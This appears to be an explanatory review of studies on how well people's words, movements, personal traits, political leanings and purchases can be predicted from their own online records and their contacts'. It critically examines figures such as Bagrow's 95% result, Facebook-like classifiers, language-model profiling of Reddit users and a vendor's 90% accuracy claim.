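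Bagrow and colleagues then measured how well contacts' posts could predict a person's words, compared with the person's own past posts. They searched a contact's earlier posts for each run of words the person wrote, and used the matches to calculate a quantity called the cross-entropy. One contact was usually a poor substitute, with predictability of 0 to 60% from the most-mentioned contact's posts, against 40 to 70% from the person's own. For several contacts, they used the longest match in any of the contacts' posts. Posts from eight or nine contacts predicted the person's words as well as the person's own past posts did, and posts from ten did significantly better.

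Contacts' posts also contained some information that the person's own posts lacked. Adding the most-mentioned contact's posts to the person's own raised predictability by 1.9%, and adding those of all 15 contacts raised it by 6.9%. Ignoring the person's own last four hours of posts lowered predictability by 1.4%, about as much as adding the one contact raised it.

Since the gains shrank with each extra contact, Bagrow and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off and extended it beyond their data. For r contacts without the person's own text, it is

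Π(r) = 0.608 − 0.734 / (2.32 + r)

The estimated limit on prediction accuracy is 60.8% using infinitely many contacts, and 64.0% when the person's own text is also included. Contacts alone therefore provide about 95% of the achievable accuracy (60.8/64.0), which is the main result.

| Text available for the prediction | Predictability | Share of 64.0% |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own past posts | 53% | 83% |
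| Strangers' posts (extrapolated) | 51.2% | 80% |
| Contacts' posts (extrapolated) | 60.8% | 95% |
| Contacts' and own posts (extrapolated) | 64.0% | 100% |

### What the 95% figure measures

The figure for strangers comes from two controls. In one, Bagrow and colleagues swapped contacts between people at random, and in the other they replaced each of a contact's posts with a random English-language post from the same hour. Real contacts were significantly more informative than either control, but predictability still levelled off at 51.2% in both controls, which is 80% on the scale that puts contacts at 95%. Much of this probably comes from the common words and phrases of English, and from events that many people discuss at once. Using a person's actual contacts instead of strangers raises the 51.2% by about 10 percentage points, and including the person's own posts adds another 3.

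Predictability also depends on what is being predicted. A 53% chance of guessing a person's next word is weak evidence that their sharing or voting can be predicted, because many correct guesses will be words like "the". Bagrow and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts a person's words well could also show how likely that person is to make certain political statements, and so be used to build a profile. That is plausible, but they did not build such profiles or test them against anything people did.

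The calculation probably also inflates the contacts' share because of how it pools them. A program that searches 15 texts will find longer matches than one that searches a single text, because there is more to search. The logarithm in the formula corrects for text length, but for groups of contacts Bagrow and colleagues used the average length of one contact's text instead of the combined length. Cutting one long text into 15 parts and labelling them as 15 people would therefore lower the estimated entropy without adding any information.

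If each contact wrote about 26,800 words, using the combined length would raise the logarithm from 14.7 to 18.6, and the estimate for 15 contacts from 6.3 bits to about 8.0. Predictability would fall from about 57% to about 43%, below the 53% from the person's own posts. This correction may be too severe, because a few contacts may supply most of the useful matches. Still, the finding that eight or nine contacts equal the person's own past depends on which length the estimate uses. The comparison between real contacts and strangers is more reliable, because both estimates used the same number of texts.

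The extrapolation adds a smaller uncertainty. The curve reaches 56.6% at 15 contacts, the most that Bagrow and colleagues observed, so about 4 of the 60.8 percentage points are extrapolated. It reaches 60.3% at 150 contacts, a common estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain. Another type of curve gave a slightly higher limit but fitted the data less well.

Bagrow and colleagues concluded that a platform might keep 95% of its predictive accuracy for someone who deleted their account. This assumes that the person's contacts would go on posting as before. But some of those posts were addressed to the person, and contacts who mentioned the person more often were more useful for prediction. Bagrow and colleagues acknowledge that a departure would change what contacts post, and they call for experiments. They also identified contacts from the person's own mentions, so a platform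 would have to reconstruct that list for someone who never joined.

Finally, the limit applies only to predictions based on the texts used to calculate it. A language model that has learned English from billions of other words has more information, so it could correctly predict more than 53% of a person's words without contradicting Fano's inequality.

### Where people go next

Physicists had applied the method to movement, a kind of behaviour, before Bagrow and colleagues applied it to words. *Limits of predictability in human mobility* (Song and colleagues, 2010) is the source of the often-repeated claim that human movement is 93% predictable. According to *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* (Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues, 2019), its data were three months of phone records from 50,000 people. The records showed which tower handled each call, and Song and colleagues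 turned them into an hourly sequence of towers for each person. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems*, the 93% hardly varied with how far people usually travelled, at least for those who ranged over more than 10 kilometres. Each person's two most-visited places accounted for about 60% of their time.

*On Predictability of Time Series* (2018) points out that a large part of the 93% comes from people staying put. Someone who is at the office at ten o'clock will probably still be there at eleven, so a program that always predicts the last location will often be right. Ikanovic and Mollgaard removed these repeats in 2017 and estimated that the next different place could be predicted at most about 71% of the time. Cuttone and colleagues later got 65% from the same data.

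The limit also depends on how finely researchers divide space and time. In 2014 Smith and colleagues, using 350-metre squares, estimated it at 93–95% for five-minute steps but only 74–78% for one-hour steps. Longer steps give a person more time to go somewhere else. They also changed N, the number of options in Fano's inequality. Song and colleagues had counted every place a person had ever visited, including places too far away to reach in one step. Counting only the reachable places lowered some limits by more than 30%.

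These corrections all suggest that 93% is too high as a measure of how well anyone could predict a person's next move. Other tests show that the method can also err in the opposite direction, because real programs have beaten the supposed maximum. Han, Sun and Zheng (2018), in *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility*, studied which road a driver would take next. They estimated the limit at around 82%, on data where a neural network had already reached 87.8%. Kulkarni and colleagues report the same problem in an earlier study of phone records by Lu and colleagues, and found it in three more datasets:

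| Data | Estimated limit | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records, Côte d'Ivoire (Lu and colleagues) | 88% | 91% |
| Car trips on city roads (Han and colleagues) | 82% | 88% |
| Phone locations, Lyon (Kulkarni and colleagues) | 50% | 76% |
| Phone locations, Lake Geneva region (Kulkarni and colleagues) | 65% | 78% |
| GPS tracks, Beijing (Kulkarni and colleagues) | 43% | 70% |

Han and colleagues attribute the low limits to slow convergence. The repetition estimate needs a long record to find most of the patterns in it. With a shorter record, the person looks more random than they are, so the estimated entropy is too high and the limit too low. The problem is worst when records are short and there are many options, as with car trips, which averaged 35 road segments in a network of tens of thousands or more. Kulkarni and colleagues add that movements far apart in time are related, and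 that the compression method misses many of these links while some neural networks detect them. Part of the gap they found may instead arise because they calculated each limit for a whole dataset but averaged the accuracy over individuals.

The amount of data can also distort comparisons between people. In *The limits of visitation entropy as a summary of mobility patterns*, De Sojo, Lehmann and Alessandretti (2026) analysed a month of GPS data from 543,155 smartphone users in ten countries. They mainly examined a simpler entropy, based on how often a person visits each place but not the order of the visits. The number of places and the number of visits together explained 90.7% of the differences in this entropy between people. Women's entropy appeared about 5% higher than men's, but the gap fell to about 1% when the researchers compared women and men with similar numbers of visits and places.

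The kind of entropy that Song and colleagues used, which takes order into account, had similar faults. Among people who visited the same number of places, those with more recorded visits had lower entropy. This fits Han and colleagues' explanation, since a longer record lets the method find more repetition. The median user had only 77 visits to 19 places in the month. A person who seems unpredictable may therefore just have a short record, and the same may be true of people who seldom post.

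*Predictability of Complex Systems* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that the predictability limit equals 1 minus the Bayes error rate, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a given task. They can therefore estimate the limit with existing statistical methods for estimating that error. They tested this approach on simulated sequences whose true limit they knew, such as one that moves to a particular next state with a fixed probability. The entropy method's estimates were sometimes far from the true value, while the new method's upper and lower bounds enclosed it. These tests don't show how well the new method works on the records of real people.

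Even if a theoretical limit is correct, programs may not come close to it. *Dynamic predictability and activity-location contexts in human mobility* contrasts theoretical limits of 70–90% with accuracies of only 10–15% for current models on similar data. Lu and colleagues reached 91%, but much of the difference is due to the task. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, Lu's group predicted each person's last location of the day, which is usually their home.

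Visits to new places are even harder to predict. Song's method includes only places already in the person's record, so it cannot represent a first visit. Cuttone and colleagues found that people who explored more were less predictable.

### Friends, and strangers in the same places

A person's movements, like their words, can be partly predicted from other people's. Chen, Kelty and colleagues (2022), in *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility*, compared friends with strangers who had visited the same place within about an hour of the person. They used public check-ins (posts announcing where someone is) from BrightKite, Gowalla and Weeplaces, along with phone records from Rio de Janeiro. They included only people with at least ten friends and ten such strangers, which left 33 to 484 people in each dataset.

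In the Weeplaces data, which covered 199 people, predictability from a person's own past averaged 47%. Median predictability was 17% from the friend whose visits coincided most often with the person's, and 12% from the stranger chosen the same way. Three strangers together gave 20%, more than the one friend. Chen and colleagues extended the curves as Bagrow and colleagues had done, and estimated limits of 44.3% for friends and 39.8% for strangers, which are 94% and 85% of the predictability from the person's own past.

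The 94% and the 95% for Twitter have different denominators, so the 94% is not a direct replication. Chen and colleagues divided by how predictable a person was from their own past, whereas Bagrow and colleagues divided by the limit from the person's past and contacts combined. With the Twitter denominator, data from friends in Weeplaces would give about 78% of the achievable accuracy, and data from strangers about 71%. Chen and colleagues also used the same pooling formula as Bagrow and colleagues, so their totals for groups are probably too high as well.

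Strangers seem to be informative because they visit the same places as the person, not because they have any contact with them. People who use the same shop and station share part of a routine even if they never meet. The more of a person's places the other people had visited, the better their movements predicted that person's, with a correlation of about 0.66 for friends and 0.67 for strangers. Strangers who visited a place up to 12 hours before or after the person were almost as informative as those who were there at the same time.

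Chen and colleagues note that check-ins record only some of a person's visits, and that online friend lists are incomplete. Gowalla also encouraged its users to discover new places, which made them harder to predict. Chen and colleagues warn that people who share their locations may reveal the movements of others who don't. But they used the person's own location record to rank friends and strangers by how often their visits coincided with the person's, and to discard those who were no better than random. An observer without that record would first have to work out which strangers to follow.

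## What likes and posts reveal about a person: studies of volunteers

To test a classifier, researchers need to know people's actual traits, so they usually ask volunteers to share their accounts and answer some questions. In these tests, classifiers are good at telling apart large groups with different tastes, such as men and women, but much worse at estimating personality. The results also depend heavily on who took part, because people who announce their politics online are easier to classify than people who don't.

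### Facebook likes

Kosinski and colleagues recruited 58,466 Americans through myPersonality, a Facebook app that offered personality tests. Together, the volunteers had liked 55,814 different things, from musicians to brands of make-up. In a table with a row for each person and a column for each thing, their 10 million likes would fill only about 0.3% of the 3.3 billion cells. The researchers used singular-value decomposition, a close relative of matrix factorisation, to compress each row into 100 numbers, or 30 for attributes such as drug use that were known for few people. They then used these numbers to predict yes/no attributes with logistic regression and quantities with linear regression. They split the volunteers into ten parts and tested the regressions on each part after fitting them to the other nine.

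| Attribute | Where the label came from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian American | Researchers looking at profile pictures (7,000 users) | AUC 0.95 |
| Male or female | Facebook profile (57,505) | AUC 0.93 |
| Gay or straight, men | "Interested in" field of the profile | AUC 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | Facebook profile (9,752) | AUC 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | Facebook profile (18,833) | AUC 0.82 |
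| Gay or straight, women | "Interested in" field of the profile | AUC 0.75 |
| Parents together until the user was 21 | Online survey (766) | AUC 0.60 |
| Age | Facebook profile (52,700) | r = 0.75 |
| Openness | Questionnaire (54,373) | r = 0.43 |
| Extraversion | Questionnaire (54,373) | r = 0.40 |
| Intelligence | Reasoning test (1,350) | r = 0.39 |
| Satisfaction with life | Questionnaire (2,340) | r = 0.17 |

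Few of these predictions relied on likes that explicitly revealed the trait. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, such as "Being Gay" or the No H8 Campaign. The model relied mostly on popular likes that each carry a little information, such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. Suppose gay men were three times as likely as straight men to like Britney Spears. With 4.3% of the men in the sample labelled gay, a like would raise the probability that a man was in that group from 4.3% to about 12%. Combining dozens of such likes can produce a strong prediction. Kosinski and colleagues conclude that someone who avoids explicitly gay content may still be identifiable.

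They also measured how much data the method needs. For 500 users with at least 300 likes each, they ran the models on random subsets of 1 to 300 likes. A single like gave better-than-chance predictions, and each further like improved them less than the one before. The median volunteer in the study had 68 likes.

### What the Facebook study could not show

The volunteers had chosen to install a personality-test app. Their average age was about 26, and 62% were women. A more serious problem is that the labels for politics, religion and sexual orientation came from the same profiles as the likes. Kosinski and colleagues had usable political views for only one volunteer in six, and religion for one in three. The AUC of 0.85 for politics therefore describes people who had stated their political views on Facebook. These people probably also like more political pages than people who keep their views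 private, though the study could not check this.

The missing people matter even more for sexual orientation. The test excluded gay men who left the "Interested in" field blank, because they had no label. A gay man who listed an interest in women counted as straight, so the test scored a prediction that he was gay as an error. The study shows that likes can separate openly gay men from other men, but it largely leaves out the men whom exposure would hurt most.

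Some of the comparisons were also easier than real-life prediction. The 0.95 for ethnicity comes from a choice between two groups and excludes the 13% of pictures that the researchers placed in neither.

Finally, the study did not predict future behavior, and some likes may have come after the attribute was already public. For example, a man may have liked the No H8 Campaign only after coming out.

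### Two decades of guessing age and gender

Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, searched for every study that automatically inferred a demographic attribute from online traces. They found 327, covering 14 attributes. The Facebook result for gender fits the wider pattern. Studies often inferred gender with 80% accuracy or more, mostly from language. Women used more pronouns, emotion words and emoticons, while men named sports teams more often and posted more links. The method also works in other languages. One study that Hinds and Joinson cite predicted the gender of Twitter users with 76% accuracy in French, 83% in Indonesian and 87% in Turkish, but only 63% in Japanese.

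Researchers know less about sensitive traits than the size of this literature suggests. Of the 327 papers, 241 dealt with gender and 157 with age, but only nine with health, eight with religion and seven with sexual orientation. The 241 gender papers are not independent of one another, since 105 of them came from one series of workshops where teams competed on datasets that the organisers supplied. Hinds and Joinson found no accepted way to judge the quality of a machine-learning study, so they graded each paper by the rank of the journal or conference that published it. That grade does not measure whether the people in a study resembled those its classifier might be used on.

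### Personality

Among the personality traits, Kosinski and colleagues predicted openness best (r = 0.43). The openness scores of people who took the same questionnaire twice had a correlation of 0.50, so the researchers concluded that likes are about as informative about openness as the test itself. But the questionnaire had only 20 questions for five traits, and a retest correlation of 0.50 means it measured openness rather badly. For the other traits, the correlations between predicted and measured scores were about half the retest correlation.

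A correlation is easier to picture as a rate of correct guesses. If the estimates and the true scores are both normally distributed, an estimate puts a person on the right side of the average with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. An r of 0.43 gives 64%, where a coin toss would give 50%. Taking the questionnaire a second time gives 67%.

Word counts reveal less than this. The standard tool, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), counts how often a person uses words from categories such as negative emotion. In *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment*, Koutsoumpis, Oostrom and colleagues (2022) combined 31 samples with 85,724 people and compared 52 of these categories with the Big Five, the traits most personality researchers use (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The strongest correlations between a category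 and a self-reported trait were between 0.08 and 0.14. Together, the 52 categories explained 5.1% of the variance on average, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23. Predictions with that correlation would correctly place 57% of people above or below average on a trait.

The same categories explained 38.5% of the variance in other people's ratings of a person's traits. One possible reason is that the raters had read or heard the words that the program counted, so the program was partly reproducing their first impression. Only 20 of the 260 pairs of trait and category were correlated in both self-ratings and observers' ratings. A classifier trained on observers' ratings may therefore look far more accurate than one trained on questionnaires without being any better at predicting how people see themselves.

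Off-the-shelf language models need no training on labelled profiles and do slightly better than word counts. According to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), Peters and Matz asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to estimate the Big Five from Facebook posts and got correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 with people's own scores. At r = 0.33, 61% of people are placed on the correct side of the average. Piastra and Catellani got correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 from written text with ChatGPT-4. They also asked the model how confident it was, but its answers were a poor guide to its accuracy.

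Language models make systematic errors as well. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reviews an experiment in which 155 Czech participants each wrote four short texts and GPT-4 rated them low, medium or high on each trait. GPT-4 often chose "high" and rarely "low". In another test the paper reviews, the correlations were mostly null or negative, and only agreeableness reached 0.25.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models a person's social-media posts and had them fill in a 60-question Big Five questionnaire as that person. The models did best on people with middling scores. For people at the extremes, they often gave answers close to the centre, or did well at one end of a trait and badly at the other. This kind of error is easy to miss because most people score near the middle, so a program that called everyone average would have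 a small typical error. But it couldn't identify unusually anxious or careless people, which is what most customers would want a personality test to do.

More posts did not reliably help either, as the open-source models' errors fluctuated and GPT-4's stayed about the same. In Koutsoumpis and colleagues' data, by contrast, longer texts gave stronger correlations, and Kosinski and colleagues' models improved with each additional like. This may be because a regression fitted to data from thousands of labelled people can learn how much weight to give each extra piece of evidence, while an off-the-shelf model relies on the associations it already has between style and character.

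### Narcissists and psychopaths

StudyFinds' *AI Can Tell If You're a Psychopath or Narcissist* (2026) reports a 2026 study of Facebook posts and the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate and deceive) and psychopathy. Leberecht, Nedderhoff and colleagues published it in the *Journal of Research in Personality*. They used an existing dataset of 266 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The dataset held each person's 15 latest status updates and answers to three questionnaires. The researchers turned these into 144 features, including age and gender, and compared seven prediction methods.

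Random Forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, had the smallest errors for all three traits and clearly beat its rivals in 15 of 18 pairwise comparisons. Leberecht and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of error is meaningful only for comparing the methods, and StudyFinds does not report how much better Random Forest did than giving everyone the average score. The programs also used age and gender, which contributed more to predictions of Machiavellianism than any choice of words.

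Plain linear regression did badly, which is unsurprising because with 144 features and only 266 people it can fit chance patterns in the data. The dataset is probably the one used in *The Dark Side of Facebook* (2014), which analysed the status updates of 304 users, the same number that Leberecht and colleagues had before exclusions. The 2014 paper could predict psychopathy and narcissism from the content of the updates, but its abstract does not list Machiavellianism among the traits it could predict.

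A study of Reddit users had more discouraging results. In *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity*, Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues (2025) asked Mechanical Turk workers to link their Reddit accounts and complete a 66-item questionnaire. Of the 331 people who linked an account, 171 had written enough to qualify. The researchers rejected 56 of them for rushing or failing attention checks, and one never submitted, leaving 114 people and about 57,000 comments. Sadistic and psychopathic tendencies were associated with more openly toxic language. But existing formulas for estimating dark traits from text matched the questionnaires poorly, and PsyPost's *The link between dark personality traits and online toxicity is more nuanced* reports that none of the associations was statistically significant.

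The Reddit study had 114 people, so a correlation had to reach about 0.18 to be significant at the 5% level. The strongest correlations that Koutsoumpis and colleagues found between words and self-reported traits were weaker than that, so the Reddit study could easily have missed a real link of the same size. Its results do make a strong link unlikely, and only a strong link would justify a judgement about one person.

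### Language models as readers of profiles

Language models are better at inferring facts about a person's life than personality, because people reveal those facts without meaning to. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

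To measure how often language models can infer personal attributes from comments, the researchers sampled 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read each profile and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes and how certain they were. They then gave the comments to nine language models, each of which made its three best guesses for each attribute. GPT-4's first guess matched the human label in 85.5% of cases, and one of its three guesses did in 95.2%. Among the Llama 2 models tested, the first guess matched in 51% of cases for the smallest and 66% for the largest.

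| Attribute | Labels from 520 profiles | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

The 85.5% covers only the 1,066 labels of which Staab and colleagues were at least "quite certain", about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for 520 profiles and eight attributes. It measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader in cases where the human could tell, and nobody asked the Reddit users whether either was right. Staab and colleagues had also restricted the comments to 381 forums likely to contain personal details. A model might find no personal clues in the comments of a random user who talks about video games.

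The labelling took the researchers about 112 hours, and they estimate that the models needed a hundredth of the money and 1/240 of the time. The experiment also shows that models use more than plain statements. When the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes places, names, dates and numbers, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the attributes that were easiest to spot, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest, although these last two figures fit 9 and 8 correct answers out of 13.

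Later work has mostly confirmed that the risk exists without measuring it on typical people. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that giving a model someone's posts and asking for a profile works poorly on real pseudonymous accounts, because the posts are ambiguous, inconsistent and mostly about nothing sensitive. To address this, the paper introduces AutoProfiler, a system of language-model agents that collects a user's Reddit or Twitter activity and analyses it step by step. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, used much simpler methods, training logistic regressions and decision trees on embeddings of Reddit comments by people whose attributes, such as gender and country of origin, were known. The classifiers often beat a naive guess, but their performance varied with the attribute and the subject of the comments.

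Better evidence would require more realistic data. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes that existing tests use clean, curated material designed to contain personal information, while real activity is noisy. *Beyond PII* (2025) also reports a lack of real-world datasets for such tests. Only 5.8% of the published work on privacy and language models that *Position* (2025) surveyed deals with this kind of indirect inference.

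### From politicians to ordinary users

*Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (Cohen and Ruths, 2013) provides the clearest measurement of how much accuracy depends on which people are studied. Several earlier papers, including one that Ruths co-wrote, had reported that a classifier could tell Republicans from Democrats on Twitter with over 90% accuracy. Cohen and Ruths suspected that the accuracy was this high because the test samples consisted largely of politicians and people who declared a party.

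Cohen and Ruths built three groups of American accounts. The first held governors, senators and representatives, and the second held users whose profiles named a party or leaning. For the third, they started with 10,000 random users whose profiles mentioned no party, and looked for tweets with political hashtags that politicians of both parties used about equally. This kept out users who were easy to classify because they repeated one party's slogans. Five paid workers then read up to ten of these tweets from each of 1,500 users, and Cohen and Ruths kept the users whose party at least three workers agreed on. About 3% of the 10,000 remained.

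On each group they trained and tested a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary that best separates two classes. Its features included each side's most distinctive words and hashtags, and how often the user tweeted. The group sizes also show what a program would score by always naming the larger party:

| Group | Users | Always naming the larger party | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
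| Politicians | 397 | 51% | 91% |
| Users who state a party or leaning | 1,837 | 53% | 84% |
| Ordinary users who discuss politics | 262 | 60% | 68% |

Against that baseline, the classifier's advantage was 40 percentage points for politicians but 8 for ordinary users, probably because ordinary Democrats and Republicans write about much the same things. The topics associated with the two parties overlapped by 37% among politicians and by 61% among ordinary users. The hashtag #obama ranked first among politicians and 568th among ordinary users.

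Even the 68% is probably too high for users in general, because it applies only to the 3% who wrote enough about politics for strangers to agree on their party. Cohen and Ruths could not label the rest, so they could not test a classifier on them.

Training on one group and testing on another also worked badly, with accuracies between 54% and 72%. Cohen and Ruths write that a classifier trained on politicians was right for only 11% of ordinary users, and that transferred classifiers did worse than chance, but neither statement matches their table of results. With only two parties, a classifier that was right 11% of the time would also be very useful, because reversing its answers would make it right 89% of the time. The table supports the milder conclusion that a classifier trained on the people who are easiest to label loses most of its advantage over chance on everyone else.

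Language models avoid part of this problem because they need no labelled group to train on. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, texts by 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated their party and by about 2,000 Reddit users. The models had to name each writer's party and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Judging one text at a time, GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, where random guessing would give 0.5. This was only slightly better than the best conventional classifiers, which reached 0.612 and 0.579.

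Most of the improvement came from combining a person's texts. Lee and colleagues got the best results by taking a majority vote over only the texts about which the model was most confident. GPT-4o then scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit from non-political texts, against 0.750 and 0.829 from political texts. Unlike in the personality study, the model predicted better when it was more confident, with macro F1 rising from about 0.5 on the texts where it was least sure to above 0.8 where it was most sure. Texts about religion predicted party almost as well as texts about politics, scoring 0.742 on Debate.org, while texts about sport, music and films predicted it poorly. Words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" were associated with confident answers.

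These results do not show that the gap has closed, because neither group resembles Cohen and Ruths' ordinary users. The Debate.org members had stated their party on a site for people who enjoy arguing. Lee and colleagues chose the Reddit users from commenters on two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats, whose comments there had received approval on average. They removed the comments from those two forums before the test, but the writers were still committed partisans, who may use partisan vocabulary when discussing other subjects. Lee and colleagues say the results may not generalise to broader populations.

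Models stronger than GPT-4o may infer more from the same text, but they cannot use what a person has not written. Most of the users Cohen and Ruths sampled at random had written too little about politics for human readers to label them. Testing a model on such people would require a random sample of users who tell researchers their party in private.

### A vendor's 90%

Companies already make much stronger claims. On 12 November 2026 the New York startup millionways introduced Thorsten-4, which it calls a "Large Psychology Model". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026), Thorsten-4 assesses 50 traits from material such as interview transcripts, emails and calls, and the company reports a predictive accuracy of 90%. The company says its research involved more than 7,000 participants, that psychologists annotated more than 35 million words, and that it checked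 the output against established psychological tests and what participants later did.

The figure is hard to judge without knowing what the model predicted and how common that outcome was. If the claim means that the model puts people on the right side of the average for a personality trait, then by the formula above its predictions would need a correlation of about 0.95 with the true scores. Published correlations for likes and text range from about 0.2 to 0.45. Even when Kosinski and colleagues' volunteers took the same test twice, their two sets of scores correlated less than 0.95. Long interviews may well reveal more than status updates do, but no published result in this record comes near 0.95.

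The company's other evidence is no more specific. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that an unnamed hedge fund trades a $50 million portfolio on the model's signals, but that the 37% return quoted for those signals comes from testing that excluded trading costs, and no live return has been disclosed. At launch, the company said that the model predicts intent, but its research page says that it does not infer intent. Several executive search firms have compared the model's readings with their own assessments of candidates, which would show whether the two agree. Researchers would have to follow the candidates after they were hired to show that the model predicts how someone does the job.

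## What contacts reveal: friends, followers and people who never joined

Contacts are most useful for predicting what a person will do when little else is known about them. Bagrow and colleagues estimated that contacts provide 95% of the achievable accuracy in predicting the next word in a person's posts. Contacts appear less useful in studies of what people buy, join and click on, because a person's own past behaviour is usually a better guide than their friends'.

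In the largest of these studies, *Predicting Individual Behavior with Social Networks*, Goel and Goldstein (2014) built a network from Yahoo's email and instant-messaging records. They linked two people if each had written to the other within a two-month period, which gave them 132 million people with an average of 11 contacts each. They tried to predict who would join an online fantasy football league, buy from a department store chain or click on an advertisement.

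### Contacts against age, sex and past behaviour

For the football league, Goel and Goldstein started with 9.3 million people who had recently visited Yahoo's sports site. Only 6% of them played in 2009, compared with about 15% of those with one contact who had played the year before and nearly 50% of those with four such contacts. For the store, they used six months of records on 588,000 registered customers to predict who would buy something in the next six months. They used logistic regressions to rank everyone by estimated probability of acting, then counted how many of the top 100,000 did act.

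| Information used for the ranking | Joined the league | Bought from the store |
|---|---|---|
| None (average of the whole pool) | 6% | 52% |
| Age and sex | 19% | 56% |
| Contacts' past behaviour | 37% | 62% |
| Age, sex and contacts' past behaviour | 49% | 63% |

Contacts' behaviour predicted both actions better than age and sex did. The gain was smaller for the store, partly because the top 100,000 made up a sixth of the store's pool but only about 1% of the league's. The store's rate also started at 52%, so no ranking could double it.

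The advantage shrank once the models included what people had done themselves. Predicting that everyone who played in 2008 would play again in 2009 would be right 79% of the time. Ranking people by age, sex and past participation raised this to 82% for the top 100,000, and adding contacts raised it to 87%. At the store, about 62% of customers who had spent $200 in the first period bought again, compared with 86% of those who had spent $1,000. Once the model included past spending, contacts added almost nothing. Goel and Goldstein expect the same wherever a company has detailed records of individuals.

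An earlier analysis of the store's sales seems to contradict this. In *Birds of a feather shop together* (2010), Goel reported that customers whose friends had spent an average of $400 spent nearly $600, more than twice the typical amount. They also spent more than other customers of the same age and sex with similar past spending. But few people have friends who spend that much, so knowing what friends spend hardly improves predictions for customers in general.

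Yahoo displayed each of ten advertisements on its front page for one day, and 7 to 8 million people in the network saw each one. For all ten, people were more likely to click if one of their contacts had clicked. Their click rate ranged from 10% higher than other people's for an insurance company to 12 times as high for a film (0.47% against 0.038%). However, only about 2,700 people, or one in 2,700, had a contact who had clicked on the film advertisement, and they accounted for about 13 of its nearly 3,000 clicks. A contact's click was strongly informative, but so few people had such a contact that the information was of almost no use to the advertiser.

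Contacts help more with a new product, since nobody has a history of buying it. *Network-Based Marketing* (Hill, Provost and Volinsky, 2006) examines a mailing in late 2004 in which a telecommunications company offered a new service to millions of people. According to the company's records, only 0.3% of the people on its original list had communicated with an existing subscriber, but they signed up at 3.4 times the rate of the others. The researchers also added to the mailing some of the subscribers' contacts whom the company's marketing models had rejected. These people signed up almost three times as often as model-selected targets with no link to a subscriber.

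Hill and colleagues then tried to improve their predictions with a model that used more than 150 facts about each person, including education, credit score and past spending. For people who were not yet customers of the company, the model's AUC was only 0.54, and adding whether they had been in touch with a subscriber raised it to 0.60. For the two groups of existing customers, the same addition raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.67 and from 0.60 to 0.64.

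More detail about the relationship improved predictions further. Among the most loyal customers who had been in touch with a subscriber, a model that used only network data, such as the number and length of their calls, had an AUC of 0.71. A model that used only the conventional facts had an AUC of 0.66, and adding those facts to the network data left the AUC at 0.71. Even so, only 4.4% of the people in the top tenth of the network model's ranking signed up.

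### Friends or similar strangers

A company that knows the tastes of all its users can predict what a person will like from similar users instead of from friends. In *When Does Social Network-Based Prediction Work?*, Hill, Benton and Van den Bulte (2013) compared the two approaches on 223,517 Twitter users and 631 brands and television programmes. They hid one brand that each user followed and tried to guess it with two methods. One ranked brands by how many of the user's followers also followed them. The other ranked brands by their popularity among the 20 users whose lists of brands overlapped most with the user's own.

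The followers' choices gave better results when each program could make only a few guesses, and the similar users' choices gave better results when it could make many. One reason is that if a person's contacts follow only five brands between them, the program can name only those five. Similar users' choices also gave better predictions within a product category, such as from one bank to another. Contacts' choices gave better predictions across categories, especially for popular brands and for users with many followers.

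Contacts were particularly good predictors for brands whose audiences were concentrated in one age group or level of education, such as children's products. This fits homophily, since friends are often of similar age and education. Predictions were not reliably better for brands followed mostly by men or mostly by women. The study has two main limitations. Following a brand on Twitter is free, so it may reflect an aspiration more than a purchase. The programs could also draw on choices the user made after following the hidden brand, because that brand was not necessarily the most recent one followed.

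Lee and Brusilovsky's study of books and films, *Cui bono?* (2025), found that few users resembled their contacts more than they resembled the closest strangers. The data came from Imhonet, a discontinued site popular in Russia and neighbouring countries, where people rated things and could follow one another without permission. For each of 17,368 users who followed someone, the study compared the 20 most similar people among the accounts the user followed and the accounts that those accounts followed with the 20 most similar people among everyone else on the site.

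Lee and Brusilovsky found that fewer than 10% of users were more similar to their contacts than to other users, whichever of four measures they used. Their reported classification rates imply that the share was about 6–7% when similarity meant rating the same books or films, and less than 2% when it meant giving them similar ratings. People may therefore read the same books as the accounts they follow without agreeing about them.

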